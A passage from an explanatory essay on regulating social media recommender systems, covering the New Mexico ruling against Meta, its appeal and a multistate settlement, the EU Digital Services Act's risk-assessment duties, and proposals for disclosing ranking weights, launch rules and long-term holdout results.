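Biedscheid worried throughout that only one company was in court. If he made Meta remove infinite scroll, teenagers could move to TikTok, and Meta would lose users without anyone being safer. The race model described earlier has the same structure. Biedscheid concluded that rules on features used by the whole industry should come from legislatures or regulators.

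According to Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), Attorney General Raúl Torrez thought the judge in the Meta case had misapplied federal law on age checks. He accepted that the next steps lie outside the courts, however, and promised to propose a state law. A US Senate committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act again in the week of the ruling. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, observes that the judge's requirements are often more rigid than the bill's flexible, risk-based duties. Flexible duties are harder to enforce but more likely to cover the ranking formula.

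Privacy law also limited what the judge could order. Most of his measures work only if Meta knows who is under 18, but the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 restricts collecting data about children under 13. He decided that he couldn't order Meta to ask children for personal data or to track them, even to check their age. The Federal Trade Commission had announced in early 2026 that in some cases it wouldn't enforce the law against age checks, but the judge gave this little weight because the commission can reverse that policy. His compromise requires Meta to improve its software for estimating age and to treat anyone whose age is in doubt as part of the younger group until they prove otherwise. In PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, the law professor Peter Ormerod says age checks can respect privacy but that this "is not easy".

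### Appeals, other trials and a settlement

Meta says it will appeal both decisions. If it posts a bond to guarantee payment, the five-year period pauses during the appeal, which Torrez expects to take months or years. He plans to ask the judge to make Meta pay in the meantime. The order shows what a judge is willing to require, but it is weaker evidence of what American law allows until the courts decide the appeal.

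In a separate case in March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Instagram and YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive features that harmed a California woman's mental health, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million*. Such a case concerns one person's injury and normally ends in compensation. It affects the algorithm's objective only indirectly, by making harm more expensive for the company.

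This could still matter a great deal, because more than 40 states and over 1,300 school districts have filed nuisance suits against social media companies (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*). In the multitask model described earlier, a company that pays for harm places a higher value on safety work and should therefore pay smaller bonuses for performance. But the payment comes late. The New Mexico ruling cites an internal report from 2018, eight years before the verdict, that described autoplay and endless scrolling as "addictive-like". Managers who earn annual bonuses have little reason to worry about a penalty that may arrive after they have left.

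In August 2026 four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, alleging that it had designed its apps to hook children and lied about the risks. Mosseri testified, as Ruwitch (2026) reports in *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta*. In a case brought by Tennessee, the executive in charge of Instagram's algorithm testified that protecting children also protects profits, according to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*. Facebook's two-year experiment with clickbait suggests he is probably right about some harms. Meta could support the claim by publishing its long-term holdout results for each protection for children.

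Meta also agreed to a multistate settlement in August, which Calvert describes as massive and voluntary. Its terms include an optional non-personalised feed, time limits for young users and an outside auditor. Roughly $5 billion depends on Meta's rivals accepting similar duties. That condition addresses Biedscheid's concern by linking Meta's obligations to what its competitors do.

An optional non-personalised feed comes closer to addressing the objective than anything in the New Mexico order, but only for people who choose it. A teenager who can't stop watching is perhaps the least likely to switch. Experiments with chronological feeds in 2020 also showed that non-personalised feeds aren't necessarily safe.

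An auditor's value depends on what it can see and publish. It can find out from launch rules and test results whether the company knowingly accepted more harm for more engagement, but will learn little about the effects of ranking if it sees only policies and lists of features. Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to hand over such material, but means that parents and researchers have to trust the auditor's conclusions. A reasonable compromise is to keep code and personal data secret and publish the harm figures.

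### Europe's duty to assess and reduce risk

The European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the serious risks that arise from their design, including their recommender systems, every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical effect. The risks include illegal content, threats to elections, and harm to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being. The platforms must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce these risks, and the act lists adapting the recommender system as one such measure.

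So the act covers an algorithm's objective but doesn't prescribe one. A company could meet its duty by changing weights, adding a harm limit or removing a feature. If the European Commission finds the result inadequate, it can order the company to comply and fine it up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. This avoids some of the difficulties Biedscheid faced, since the same duty applies to all large platforms and the regulator doesn't have to write a formula. But "reasonable, proportionate and effective" is hardly more measurable than what New Mexico asked for, and a dispute over its meaning can last for years.

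Large platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and pay for an independent audit every year. They publish the audit reports but may remove confidential information. The audits check whether a company has met the act's requirements, including the risk assessment, so a poor assessment should count against the company. But an auditor who relies mainly on the company's account of its own protections could miss gaps like those that KGI, the research institute at Georgetown University, found in published assessments.

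The Commission has moved fastest on individual features. In April 2024 it opened a case about TikTok Lite, a version of the app that gave people points for watching videos. By August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards from the EU. The Commission's broader cases on addictive design, opened against TikTok in February 2024 and Meta in May 2024, have taken much longer. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the act. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and said TikTok would need to change the basic design of its service. TikTok rejected the finding. A preliminary finding gives the company a chance to reply, so the Commission has not yet ruled that the law requires a different objective.

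### What companies should have to disclose

An outsider evaluating an objective needs to know its weights, how the company judges its teams, and how the system affects people over time. *Better Feeds*, the KGI report, calls for platforms to disclose all three. To show the effects over time, it recommends that platforms run long-term holdouts, publish the combined results, and have an independent party check them.

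Scoring weights, launch rules and holdout experiments each reveal something the others don't. A careful reader in 2018 could have seen from the points in Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric that quarrels would rank highly. Only the company's launch rules could have revealed that it rejected corrections that lowered the same metric. A holdout, which keeps a change from some users for comparison, can show how much harm resulted, provided it lasts long enough and measures the right thing.

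A May 2026 paper from Australia's eSafety Commissioner stresses the cumulative effect of many similar posts. The company should therefore report, along with averages, how many people in each group of a holdout experiment saw ten, fifty or a hundred diet videos in a week.

The New Mexico ruling shows how little existing disclosures achieve. Judge Biedscheid found that Meta's prevalence reports were hard to find and insufficient to inform the public about the risks to young people. Lubin had testified that the reports measure how well Meta deals with the problems it can detect, rather than how common the problems really are. The order requires Meta to show minors a weekly banner with links to safety information and to file a public compliance report every six months. Neither has to include ranking weights or experimental results. The banner is a particularly weak remedy for compulsive use,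 since Biedscheid described the apps as "irresistibly compelling" for many users.

Companies object that disclosure helps spammers and endangers privacy. The spam concern is strongest for the classifiers that detect rule-breaking, which X withheld for that reason, and weakest for holdout results, which don't show anyone how to get past a filter. Publishing those results needn't endanger privacy either, because they are totals for large groups. Privacy is harder to protect when researchers want data on individual accounts. Biedscheid's solution was to let university review boards, instead of Meta, decide which researchers are qualified and which methods are ethical. Under this arrangement, Meta still holds the data but can't reject a study because it dislikes the question.
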